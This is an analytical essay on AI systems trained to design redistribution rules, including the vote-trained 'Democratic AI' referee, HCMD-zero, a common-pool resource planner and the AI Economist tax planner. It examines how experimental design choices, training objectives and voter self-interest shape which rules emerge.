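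Koster and colleagues interpret the sanction as showing that people in such dilemmas prefer rules that let a group punish free riders. That fits how people voted when endowments were equal. But it is hard to say how much of the sanction reflects a dislike of free riding and how much the way the formula counts losers.

In the University of Exeter's *'Democratic AI' makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, Oliver Hauser, an economist on the team, stresses that the system found these policies only by learning to maximize votes. The objective has no term for free riders or a threshold at one half, although fractions of endowment are among the network's inputs and in the voting formula.

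### How people voted

In the journal article by Koster and colleagues, the learned rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian. It also won 57.2 percent against a version of the network trained on simulated players who simply tried to earn as much as possible.

The results varied with inequality. The percentages below come from the vote counts in the article's figure, and each is the share that voted for the learned rule:

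| Coins per tail (head has 10) | Against strict egalitarian, all players | Against libertarian, all players | Against liberal egalitarian, all players | Against liberal egalitarian, tails only | Against liberal egalitarian, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 61.4 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 60.2 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 59.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 40.0 |
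| 10 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 62.4 |

The published vote counts contain two discrepancies, neither of which changes who won. The libertarian counts add up to 716 votes in the article's figure but 740 in its text, so the overall share could be 62.8 percent instead of 60.8. The preprint by Koster and colleagues gives 43.5 percent, or 162 of 372 votes, for the most unequal games against the liberal egalitarian rule. The journal figure gives 46.0 percent, or 162 of 352, and only 352 is consistent with the total of 1,744 votes in that contest.

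The learned rule beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality. It lost only once, to the liberal egalitarian rule when the tail players had two coins each. That loss is small enough to be chance. Even if all 352 votes were independent, evenly divided voters would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, and votes within a group are not independent because its members played the same game. Koster and colleagues conclude that the two rules were about equally good when inequality was high.

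The learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule by the most when everyone started with ten coins. The libertarian rule is identical to the liberal egalitarian rule under those conditions, so the bottom row tests the same comparison twice. Across both tests, the learned rule won 319 of 500 votes, or 64 percent. Because everyone started with the same amount, those votes must have come from how the learned rule treated people who gave different amounts, including any effect this had on how much everyone gave, and not from any help to the poor.

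The virtual players gave the network only 51 to 52 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues. Among real people with equal endowments, the network's advantage was much larger. The preprint also reports that the liberal egalitarian rule is already optimal in simulations with two-coin tails, which would leave a network little to discover there.

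The learned rule favored the poorer players compared with the libertarian rule. In the four unequal conditions of that contest, 77 percent of tails but only 22 percent of heads voted for it. But in the most unequal games against the liberal egalitarian rule, most heads voted for the learned rule and most tails voted against it. People's votes mostly followed their own payouts, so the learned rule probably treated the head better than the liberal egalitarian rule did. One reason to do so is that the head can lose coins by contributing. If all four players give everything, the fund is 25.6 coins, and the head needs 39 percent of it to match the ten coins she could have kept, but payment strictly by fraction gives her only 25 percent.

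Each percentage in the last column is based on fewer than a hundred votes, and the drop to 40 percent when the tails had eight coins has no obvious explanation.

### Against human referees

The standard rules are simple formulas that don't depend on how people react to them. A person dividing the money might do better, so Koster and colleagues also tested the network against human referees. They recruited 61 people who had played the game before and offered them £2 for every vote they won.

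The referees trained for up to an hour. They ran three ten-round games with virtual players and learned after each one how many votes they had won, calculated with the same formula used to train the network. They also took a quiz on the game and averaged 94.6 percent by their second attempt. Then they refereed for real groups in which the head had ten coins and each tail had four. The researchers chose these endowments because they had been difficult for the network, and because tails with only two coins have few choices to make. Speed could have given the network an unfair advantage, so the researchers delayed its decisions by times they had recorded from people in a pilot. With the delays, the network averaged 40 seconds a round and the human referees averaged 33.

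The network won 138 of 219 votes, or 63 percent. It won 69 percent of the votes from tails and 45 percent of those from heads. The network and the human referees differed mainly in how strongly they responded to contributions. The human referees were more reluctant than the network was to give the head a low payout, and they paid tails too little extra for giving generously from the little they had.

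This happened even though the human referees could remember earlier rounds and reward or punish players for past behaviour, while the network had data only on the current round. But the network had trained on about five million simulated games, and each human referee had practised on three. Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. That experience may have hurt them here if it taught them to be gentle with the head. Economists with more time and the same simulator might have done better. The players also didn't know which referee was human, and some might have voted differently if they had.

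### How the rule combines equality and desert

Koster and colleagues point out that the learned rule fits no single philosophy of justice. Each of the three standard rules would produce some different payouts. The strict egalitarian rule would pay a person who gave nothing the same as everybody else. The libertarian rule would pay a head who gives ten coins five times as much as a tail who gives two, even though both gave all they had. The liberal egalitarian rule comes closest, but it would pay someone who gives 40 percent of her coins half as much as someone who gives 80 percent, while the learned rule pays the person who gives 40 percent almost nothing.

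Tacchetti and colleagues say the rule combines ideas from opposite ends of the political spectrum. It redistributes according to opportunity, which they call progressive, and penalizes free riders.

The equality in this hybrid concerns starting points. Chance decided who got ten coins and who got two, and measuring contributions as fractions cancels that luck. To the extent that the learned rule pays by fraction, four players who give the same fraction receive the same payout, whether they started rich or poor. If they all give everything, they also end the round with equal holdings, because nobody has kept any coins. The desert comes from what players do with their coins, since those who give a larger fraction earn more.

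Liberal egalitarianism already combined equality and desert in this way. Koster and colleagues, citing the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, summarize it as holding people accountable for their actions but not for their initial advantages. One could therefore call the learned rule a severe version of liberal egalitarianism, with the addition of a steep drop in payouts around one half.

The drop is hard to justify on merit alone. Someone who gives 45 percent of her coins seems only slightly less deserving than someone who gives 55 percent, so a payout based on merit would treat them almost alike. The drop makes more sense as an incentive, because it gives people near the line a strong reason to give a little more. It also suits a referee who is counting votes, since it moves coins from people who give little to people who give a lot. A merit principle and a vote-winning incentive would both pay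 low givers less, so we can't tell from the payouts alone which better explains the rule.

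## Did that rule come from the voters or from the design of the experiment?

The learned rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they give, and pays almost nothing to those who give less than about half. Koster and colleagues take this as a sign of what people in such games prefer. But they also wrote the formula for the simulated votes and chose the training opponent, the network's inputs and the number of rich players. Each of these choices could have pushed training towards this rule, whatever real voters wanted.

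### What people voted for

The best evidence that the rule came from the voters is in the votes people cast after training. Koster and colleagues tried to predict each vote from three differences between the learned rule and its rival over ten rounds: the voter's payout divided by endowment, the voter's payout in coins, and the whole group's contributions. The table gives a t statistic for each, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be chance.

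| Learned rule against | Payout relative to endowment | Payout in coins | Group's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.70 | 1.93 | −0.30 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.70 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.50 |
| Mechanism trained on selfish simulated players | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Payout relative to endowment was the only significant predictor against all four rivals. These were new voters, so the result supports the pilot finding on which the simulated votes were based. Models that also included inequality within the group or other players' payouts fitted less well.

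However, payout in coins has the larger t statistic in two of the four contests, and the simulation left it out. If real votes depend on both payout in coins and payout relative to endowment, one more coin for a player with endowment e shifts that player's vote in proportion to a + b/e, where a is the effect of payout in coins and b is the effect of payout relative to endowment. If the two terms are equal for a player endowed with 10 coins, b is 10a. A coin then has a weight of 2a for that player and 6a for one endowed with 2 coins, a ratio of three to one. The simulated votes implied five to one, so they may have exaggerated how easily a referee could win a poorer player's vote.

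After voting, players answered seven questions comparing the referees. All the answers predicted votes except the one about leniency. By far the strongest predictor was which referee would make the voter better off, with a t statistic of about 26. People also tended to vote for the referee they considered fairer, but they gave that answer after voting and may have called a referee fair because it had paid them well. Koster and colleagues conclude that people voted mostly, but not exclusively, out of self-interest.

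That conclusion makes it harder to separate the voters' influence from the design's. If people mostly vote for their own earnings, the winning rule depends heavily on who the experimenters made rich and who they made poor.

### Three poorer voters and one rich one

Every unequal group in the voting experiments had one player with 10 coins and three with fewer. Koster and colleagues wanted the groups to resemble real income distributions, in which disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones.

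Suppose instead that three players had 10 coins and one had 2, and that everyone gave everything. The fund would be 51.2 coins. Payment by fraction would give each player 12.8, while payment by coins would give each rich player 16 and the poor player 3.2. After ten rounds, the formula for simulated votes would give each rich player a 99 percent chance of voting for payment by coins, even though the formula favours the poor. With one rich player and three who have 2 coins, the majority does better under payment by fraction, which gives each poorer player 6.4 coins, than under payment by coins, which gives 3.2. The pilot data included groups with 10, 9, 8 and 3 coins, but the referee trained only on games with one head and three equally endowed tails.

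A poor majority can also hide voters' concern for fairness. In *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution*, Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2011) had groups of five students vote fifteen times on a level of redistribution, and the median vote decided the outcome. Rich members earned most at level 1, which gave them 200 points and the poor 60. Poor members earned most at level 8, which gave them 92 points and the rich 132. In groups with three poor members, 95 percent of outcomes matched what purely self-interested voters would produce, although only 32 percent of the rich members' votes were self-interested. In groups with three rich members, only 46 percent of outcomes matched, because a single generous rich voter could move the median.

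In the coin game, each referee's chance of running the final rounds equalled its share of the votes, which amounts to drawing one ballot at random rather than taking the median. Höchtl and colleagues also tested groups in which one randomly drawn vote decided the outcome. Members of those groups voted close to their self-interest, with averages of 1.3 to 1.5 among the rich and 8.4 to 8.6 among the poor. Under the median rule, rich members in the minority had averaged 3.9. The coin game's voting rule may likewise encourage people to vote for their own earnings.

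### Fractions in the formula, the inputs and the opponent

Several design choices favour measuring contributions as fractions of endowment. The vote formula divides payouts by endowments, so a coin given to a poorer player wins more simulated votes. The network also received each player's fraction as an input. It could have calculated the fractions from the endowments and contributions, but receiving them directly makes a rule based on fractions easier to learn. Koster and colleagues don't report training a version without this input.

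The liberal egalitarian rule, which served as the training opponent, already paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. It was chosen because it won the simulated tournament, but the tournament results show little preference for paying by fraction over paying by the number of coins contributed.

The liberal egalitarian rule won about 65 percent of the simulated votes against rules that paid players only for what others gave, and about 58 percent against rules that weighted a player's own contribution and the others' average contribution equally. It won only 53.3 percent against the libertarian rule and 50.6 percent against the rule halfway between the two, both of which also pay players only for their own contributions. The simulated voters clearly favoured payment for one's own contribution, but they were almost indifferent to whether it was measured in coins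 or as a fraction of what the player started with. A slightly different vote formula could have made the halfway rule the training opponent.

Real votes give somewhat more support to paying by fractions. At every level of inequality, the learned rule won a larger share of votes against the libertarian rule, which pays by coins, than against the liberal egalitarian rule, which pays by fractions. But most of these voters were tails, who had a financial reason to prefer fractions. Koster and colleagues report no direct vote between the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules.

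None of this explains the harsh treatment of low givers. The liberal egalitarian rule has no threshold at one half, and nothing in training rewarded the network for resembling its opponent. The learned rule also beat proportional payment when everyone started with 10 coins, in which case it doesn't matter whether contributions are measured in coins or fractions. But a single network handled every set of endowments, so training on the unequal games could have affected its payouts in the equal ones.

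### Simulated players who only wanted money

Koster and colleagues trained their second mechanism on self-interested simulated players to find out whether they needed human data. Each of these *rational players* had a number called generosity, g, and contributed

c = e / (1 + e^(−g)),

where the e on top is the endowment and the one below is the mathematical constant 2.718. After each round, a player changed g in the direction that would have raised their own earnings if everyone else had contributed the same as before. Unlike people, these players knew the redistribution rule exactly. They voted by the same formula as the imitation players, so the test changed how simulated players contributed and not how they voted.

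The resulting mechanism paid heads in unequal games so little that they stopped contributing. In a vote among 736 new people, it won 42.8 percent of the votes against the original learned rule. Both mechanisms had the same training opponent, network inputs and vote formula, so those three things alone don't determine the rule. The data on how people contribute also affected it, particularly how much the head received.

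The original rule's share of the vote varied a good deal with the endowments:

| Coins per tail (head has 10) | Voted for the original learned rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 51.4% |
| 6 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 64.5% |
| 10 | 48.0% |

Most of the original rule's lead came from the games in which tails had 6 or 8 coins. In the other three conditions combined, it won 227 of 440 votes, or 52 percent. If the rational mechanism lost because it drove the head out, it should have lost most heavily when the tails had least, since the head's coins matter most then. The head holds 10 of the group's 16 coins when each tail has 2, but only 10 of 34 when each has 8. When endowments were equal, the two mechanisms were about equally popular. Koster and colleagues suggest that self-interested simulated players may be a good enough model of people there.

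Training on selfish simulated players can also work in unequal games if the mechanism has a different goal. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a mechanism on such players in a nearly identical game, with endowments in the ratio 10:5:4:3, but rewarded it for the group's total earnings. The group earned more in total than under equal, random or either kind of proportional payment, and the advantage carried over to 236 groups of people. The human result is less secure than the number of groups suggests, because the researchers had to discard 39 percent of the responses, which were random moves made in place of players who had dropped out.

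The failure of the vote-trained mechanism therefore doesn't show that people are far from selfish. A referee that maximizes total earnings is rewarded for keeping the richest player contributing. One that maximizes votes is rewarded for taking coins from that player until she stops contributing, so it probably needs a more accurate model of when she will stop.

### Training without a fixed opponent or vote formula

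Balaguer and colleagues built the follow-up system, HCMD-zero, without the liberal egalitarian opponent or the hand-written vote formula. They started with an untrained network as the referee. Groups of people played two ten-round games and voted for the one they preferred. The referee applied the same rule in both, so the games differed only in how people happened to play. From these data the researchers fitted one model of how people contribute and another of how they vote. They then trained the referee to win simulated votes against a copy of itself, and recruited new groups to play under the improved version.

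After seven cycles, further training brought no meaningful gain. The process had used 1,242 human games, about a quarter of the 4,809 behind the original rule. It had involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000.

For each game, the model of voting took the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players in all ten rounds, multiplied each of these 120 numbers by a fitted coefficient and added up the results. The difference between the two games' totals gave the chance of voting for each. In a sum of this kind, a coin adds the same amount whether the voter's endowment is 2 or 10. Unless the researchers had already divided payouts by endowments, which they don't mention, a coin for a rich player counted as much near a tie as a coin for a poor one, instead of a fifth as much.

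Yet HCMD-zero arrived at a similar rule. It broadly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and Balaguer and colleagues describe a threshold below which it treated contributions as free riding and returned nothing. The penalties grew during training. In games with 8-coin tails, a head who gave nothing while the tails gave 2 coins each received about 17 percent of the fund after four cycles and 6.1 percent after seven. Paying strictly by fraction would give such a head nothing, so HCMD-zero differed from the liberal egalitarian rule mainly in how it treated people who gave a little. The researchers compared the two learned rules using heat maps and gave no numerical measure of their similarity.

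Even if every coin counts equally near a tie, the referee can still gain votes by favouring the tails, because they outnumber the head. Suppose a transfer from the head lowers her chance of approving from 50 to 5 percent and raises each of the three tails' chances from 50 to 73 percent. The referee loses 0.45 expected votes from the head and gains 0.69 from the tails.

In the final test, HCMD-zero won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, nearly the same as the original rule's 54.5 percent. If voters had no preference, a result this strong would occur just under 6 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. The liberal egalitarian rule was also the only rival tested. Tacchetti and colleagues later described the mechanism as more popular than strong policies devised by people, a stronger claim than this result supports. HCMD-zero's similarity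 to the original rule is better evidence than the vote that the original opponent and formula were unnecessary.

HCMD-zero also suggests that voters' behaviour is not fixed. Models fitted to early groups became progressively worse at predicting the contributions and votes of later groups, which played under different versions of the referee. Balaguer and colleagues interpret this as people changing their behaviour in response to the referee, but it could also be because models generally predict the data they were fitted to better than new data.

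### What both tests left in place

Together the two tests changed only some of the design:

| Design choice | Training on rational players | HCMD-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Votes depend on payout relative to endowment | Kept | Replaced with a fitted model |
| Liberal egalitarian training opponent | Kept | Replaced with copies of the referee |
| Fractions among the network's inputs | Kept | Unclear |
| No memory, same treatment for players in the same position | Kept | Kept |
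| Whole fund paid out | Kept | Kept |
| Unearned endowments | Kept | Kept |
| One head and three tails | Kept | Kept |
| Referee shown as changing an equal split | Kept | Not reported |

The entry for fractions is unclear because Balaguer and colleagues list the referee's inputs as endowments and fractions in one passage but endowments and contributions in another.

The referee has no memory, so if a head gives 9 coins in each of nine rounds and 4 in the tenth, the learned rule pays her as a low giver in the tenth. A referee with memory might have been more forgiving. The human referees had memory and were gentler with the head, but they differed from the network in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory.

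Paying out the whole fund makes penalties more effective at winning votes, because whatever the referee withholds from a low giver goes to the other voters. If withheld coins disappeared instead, a penalty would win votes only by leading people to give more. The referee also couldn't pay anyone less than zero or take coins that players had kept, which may explain part of the threshold. If fining low givers would have won more votes, a referee that couldn't fine them would pay them all close to nothing, and payouts would look flat up to the level of giving where the fines would have stopped.

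The display may have favoured equality. After the opening rounds of equal payouts, players' screens showed what each of them would have received from an equal split, next to what the referee paid, so a payout below an equal share could look like a loss. Koster and colleagues ran extra games in which players also experienced a block of libertarian payouts before playing under the referees, and say that people behaved almost identically and still preferred the learned rule. They don't report the figures, and the added block came after the equal one, so players still had the equal split as a starting point.

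Both systems also learned from people recruited online. For the original rule, these people were in Britain and the United States. Participants bring expectations from outside the game. In the voting experiment in *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*, most votes on tax rates gravitated to what Americans actually pay, about 20 to 25 percent for most residents.

The unearned endowments are perhaps the most important untested design choice, because they may help explain why the rule pays by fraction. Chance decided who got 10 coins, so the head had no special claim to them. Höchtl and colleagues suggest that people may vote for less redistribution when they feel entitled to incomes they have earned. In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) ran a laboratory experiment in which inequality was earned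 in some cases and arbitrary in others. The coin game could do the same by giving the 10 coins to whoever scored highest on a quiz. If tails vote only to raise their own earnings, they would still favour payment by fraction. If they also care about desert, some should accept payment by coins, and a network trained on their votes could learn a different rule.

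## Do equality and desert also appear when the goal is total income or a written welfare formula?

The rules described so far came from training on votes. If equality and desert come from voters' approval, a system with a different goal should learn different rules. Researchers have tried two other goals for a *social planner*, an algorithm that sets allocations or taxes for a whole group. Some rewarded the planner only for the total that people took home, while others wrote a concern for equality into its objective.

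### A pool that players have to refill

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which four players share a pool of 200 "flowers". In each round the planner hands out flowers from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned flowers grow by 40 percent, but the pool never holds more than 200. If it falls to zero, the game ends. Games lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know the number in advance.

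If the planner hands out all 200 flowers, the players together have to return about 143 to refill the pool, because 143 × 1.4 is about 200. They can keep the other 57, or 29 percent, in every round. A player who keeps a larger share earns more for a while but leaves less for everyone.

The researchers first wrote a family of simple rules:

offer to player i = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (i's share of the flowers returned last round)

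Setting w = 1 gives everyone an equal offer, and setting w = 0 makes offers proportional to what players returned. Under the equal rule, players lose by returning flowers, as in the coin game, because each flower they return brings them back only 0.35 of a flower. Most pools quickly collapsed, and only 5 percent of groups reached the last round with all four players still receiving flowers.

Under the proportional rule, players gain by returning flowers, because each returned flower brings back 1.4 flowers as long as the pool is below its ceiling. But a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and remain excluded for the rest of the game. In 60 percent of groups, at least one player was still active at the end, but no group still had all four players active.

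The planner was a neural network trained on simulated players, which imitated people as in the vote experiments. It received the pool's size and each player's last offer and return, had a memory of earlier rounds, and could leave part of the pool undistributed. Its reward was the total number of flowers the players kept over all rounds, with no term for equality or merit.

With new human players, the learned planner produced total earnings about 150 percent higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules tested first. Earnings were also more equal, with a *Gini coefficient* (0 when everyone has the same, 1 when one person has everything) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The coefficient was lower still under the equal rule, at about 0.1, because nobody earned much. The pool lasted to the end in 65 percent of the planner's games,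 and all four players were still active in more than half of those.

Koster and colleagues found that the planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was nearly full. It gave more equally as flowers became plentiful. It often cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. So a player's return still affected what she received, as a desert rule would require. The researchers note that the vote-trained referee also combined redistribution with penalties.

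### Why sharing raised the total

Maximising total earnings doesn't in itself favour equality. One player who received all 200 flowers and returned 143 would keep 57 a round, as much as four players sharing the pool would keep together. Koster and colleagues cite an old maxim from resource economics that the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend.

Sharing helped in this game because excluded players have no flowers and so can't replenish the pool. Each exclusion leaves the pool dependent on fewer people, and when only one is left, a few greedy rounds by that person end the game.

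The ceiling on the pool also matters. Suppose the pool is full, all four players receive 50 flowers, and each returns 36, which is enough to refill it. If one player returns 46 instead, the pool still holds only 200, but under the proportional rule her next offer rises to about 60 and the others' offers fall to about 47. A planner that maximizes total earnings gains nothing from this competition. It can bring back players who return less, because the pool has flowers to spare. Koster and colleagues report that bringing excluded players back moved the average return close to the ideal 71 percent.

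The human games fit this explanation. Under the proportional rule, groups that earned more were also more unequal. Under the learned planner, in games that lasted to the end, groups that earned more tended to be more equal, with a correlation of −0.5 between total earnings and the Gini coefficient. This doesn't prove that equality raised earnings, since a group of four cooperative people would be both richer and more equal under such a planner.

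A planner with the same goal might have much less reason to share if there were no ceiling, or if people could produce without first receiving flowers. The game also doesn't test the earlier finding about correcting unearned advantages, because all four players started in the same position. The researchers had built the network to ignore which player was which, so it had to make equal offers in the first round.

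### A rule simple enough to explain

Koster and colleagues then condensed the planner's behaviour into a formula. They kept the family of simple rules but let the weight on equality depend on the size of the pool:

w = (pool / 200)²²

They chose the exponent 22 because it gave the highest total earnings with simulated players. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

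| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal division | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The steepness arises because players can return only whole flowers. Someone who receives 0.3 of a flower has to keep it and remains shut out. An excluded player needs an offer large enough to start contributing again, and the pool can provide one only when it is nearly full.

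With new groups of people, the formula and the learned planner both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule and did not differ significantly from each other. The formula's results were the most equal of the three. The researchers then trained a second planner on a larger set of human games and compared it with the formula in 80 groups each. The new planner earned the players slightly more, and the formula's results were again more equal.

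The players nevertheless rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Training a system on those ratings would have favored the formula over the planner that earned players more money.

It isn't clear that players preferred the formula for its equality. They had read an explanation of how it worked, including that it gave to everyone when flowers were plentiful, while players under the learned planner had read only that it aimed to make them all as much money as possible. An explanation can make a rule seem fairer as well as clearer. Each group also rated only the manager it had played under, so nobody compared the two directly.

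### The same goal on a network

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, gave a planner a similar goal in a simulation that used no human data. Fifty individuals are linked in a network, and each is the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours. Individuals either contribute to the pools or don't, and they tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Anyone whose holdings fall below a minimum can't contribute. The planner divides the pools, and its reward is the individuals' average holdings.

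On networks with a few highly connected hubs, nearly everyone contributed under the learned planner, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. Under proportional division, only about half contributed, and the coefficient reached about 0.65. Equal division drove both contributions and holdings close to zero. Even if everyone had contributed, the best equal division could have achieved on such a network is a coefficient of about 0.28, close to the planner's, because hubs collect from more pools.

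Oin and colleagues stress that their reward doesn't guarantee a low Gini coefficient, because a high average can coexist with great inequality. With the reward alone and no hand-written rules to learn from, all eight training runs failed, as did all eight in which the planner imitated only equal and proportional division. Seven of eight succeeded when the planner could also imitate a rule based on Koster and colleagues' formula during the first half of training. The planner therefore didn't rediscover that formula independently, although it trained without any pressure to imitate it in the second half.

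The finished planner also differed in using equality most when resources were scarce, whereas in the flower game equality came with abundance. On networks where everyone has four neighbours, Oin and colleagues approximated the planner's decisions as a mixture of proportional division, equal division and payment to the individual at the centre of the pool. Equal division had a weight of 40 percent where local holdings were lowest and between 1 and 12 percent elsewhere, probably because poor individuals need help to stay above the minimum for contributing. However, the approximation was least accurate where holdings were lowest. Where they were highest, almost everyone contributes, so equal and proportional payouts are nearly the same and the weights are not very informative.

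### Writing equality into the goal

Researchers at Harvard University and the software company Salesforce instead chose a welfare formula themselves. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. In a longer study, also titled *The AI Economist* (2021), they tested two objectives in several versions of that economy.

Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Workers with little skill learn to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled buy materials and build. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of each year, all workers receive equal shares of the revenue.

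Each worker is a neural network that maximizes its own utility,

uᵢ = (Cᵢ^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − Lᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the worker's coins and Lᵢ the labour it has done. The planner's first objective is a weighted sum of these utilities, with weights proportional to 1/Cᵢ. The 2021 paper calls this utilitarian, although the 2020 paper had kept that word for a sum with equal weights. The second objective is

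equality × productivity,

where productivity is the total number of coins and equality is 1 − N/(N − 1) × the Gini coefficient for N workers. Equality is 1 when all workers have the same and 0 when one has everything.

The planner and the workers both learn, and each changes the problem the other faces. If the planner tries very high taxes too early, workers who can't yet earn anything may learn that work never pays. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced largely random tax rates under a gradually rising cap. This taught the workers to respond to many different rates before the planner did much optimizing.

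Of the tax systems that Zheng and colleagues compared in this economy, having no taxes always gave the highest total income and the lowest equality. A planner rewarded only for total income would therefore have had little reason to redistribute. The flower game rewarded sharing because players need flowers to produce more flowers. Workers in this economy, however, can gather wood no matter how poor they are, so a transfer to them adds little to what they can produce. The tax that pays for it also discourages others from working.

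### How the two formulas weight a coin

"Equality times productivity" sounds like a balance between two concerns, but it implies exact welfare weights. Substituting the definition of the Gini coefficient turns the objective into

total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs of workers) / (N − 1).

Giving one more coin to the worker ranked k-th from the bottom raises the score by 2(N − k)/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers. With four workers, a coin for the poorest adds 2 to the score and a coin for the richest adds nothing.

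Suppose the workers hold 50, 100, 200 and 400 coins. The table compares the two objectives, with the first one's weights held fixed while the coin arrives:

| Worker's coins | Value of one more coin under inverse-income utility (richest worker = 1) | Points added to equality × productivity by one more coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.9 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

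Both formulas favour the poor, but in different ways. If the poorest worker held 5 coins instead of 50, the first figure would rise from 12.9 to about 219. The second would stay at 2, because it depends only on rank. The second formula also ignores labour, so it gives the same score however hard people worked for their coins.

The richest worker's earnings still affect the second formula through taxes. If that worker earns one more coin at a tax rate of 40 percent, the equal rebates raise the score by exactly 0.4, and the part the worker keeps adds nothing. The planner therefore has a reason to keep its best builder working, but only to raise money it can pass on to others. Zheng and colleagues trained their planner on this product without stating these weights, and a reader could easily miss them because productivity appears in the formula as a separate goal.

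### The taxes that the planner chose

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy where Saez's assumptions hold, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula. In the trading economy it did better:

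| Open map | Gain over Saez in inverse-income utility | Gain over Saez in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four workers | 8% | 12% |
| Ten workers | 2% | 8.6% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the planner's advantage over Saez's formula. The formula maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, and Zheng and colleagues gave it inverse-income weights. They adjusted its estimate of how people respond to taxes for each objective, but kept the weights that suited the first. In the left-hand column, where the planner and the formula have roughly the same objective, the planner's gain with ten workers is small.

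The planner's advantage on that goal seems to come from trade. Saez's analysis assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes. In the simulation, a higher tax on incomes of 204 to 510 coins leads the most skilled worker to buy less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though neither earns enough to pay that rate.

With four workers, the planner learned similar taxes for both objectives. Under the utility objective, the highest rates on average applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates just below and above that range. With ten workers, rates between 9 and 160 coins followed different patterns under the two objectives, and overall rates were lower for equality times productivity. Saez's taxes always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on the utility objective, but often scored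 lower on equality times productivity, particularly with ten workers.

The tax rates also depended on where workers started. In some versions of the economy, water divides the map and only one half has both wood and stone. When the two most skilled workers started in that half, the planner that maximized equality times productivity taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the other half, it did the reverse. The objective was the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the tax rates might conclude that the designers had changed their minds about the rich. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these rates.

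### What the written formula left unsaid

A designer who writes down a welfare formula still makes distributive choices elsewhere, such as rebating the tax revenue equally. If four workers earn 400, 100, 100 and 0 coins and pay a flat tax of 30 percent, the revenue is 180 coins and each receives 45. After tax and rebate, the highest earner loses 75 coins, the middle two gain 15 each, and the worker who earned nothing gains 45.

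Other tax rates would change the size of the net transfers but not their order, because rates can't fall below zero and so a worker who earns more never receives a larger net transfer. The planner can't top up low wages, as some governments do to reward work. The vote-trained referee paid almost nothing to people who gave nothing, but this planner must give idle workers a full share of whatever it collects, even if rewarding work might serve its goal better.

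The planner also sees income but not skill or labour, so it can't base taxes on effort, even though the simulation contains the information needed to do so. A worker who earns 30 coins from one house pays the same tax as one who builds three houses at 10 coins each. The referee in the coin game, by contrast, could see what fraction of their endowment people gave. Desert remains in the tax economy mainly because workers keep part of what they earn.

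The tax brackets were also fixed. Zheng and colleagues took them from the 2018 US federal income tax, converting each thousand dollars to one coin, so all of a worker's yearly income between 204 and 510 coins was taxed at the same rate.

The shape of the utility curve is another choice. With an exponent of 0.77, doubling someone's coins lowers the value of one more coin by about 15 percent. Under logarithmic utility, a common alternative, it would halve. All workers share the same curve, so nobody needs more money than anyone else to live equally well, and there are no differences in need for a need-based rule to address. Using the Gini coefficient is a further choice, because it measures inequality in coins and treats two workers with equal coins as equals even if one worked three times as hard.

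### People, critics and larger simulations

The 2020 version of the planner, trained on equality times productivity, beat Saez's formula by 16 percent on that objective among simulated workers. It also set a higher top tax rate and gave larger net subsidies to low earners. When Zheng and colleagues tested the planner's taxes on people recruited online, the taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity. They did better on inverse-income welfare, which the planner hadn't been trained on. Which system looks better for real people therefore depends on which of the two measures is used, though both favour the poor.

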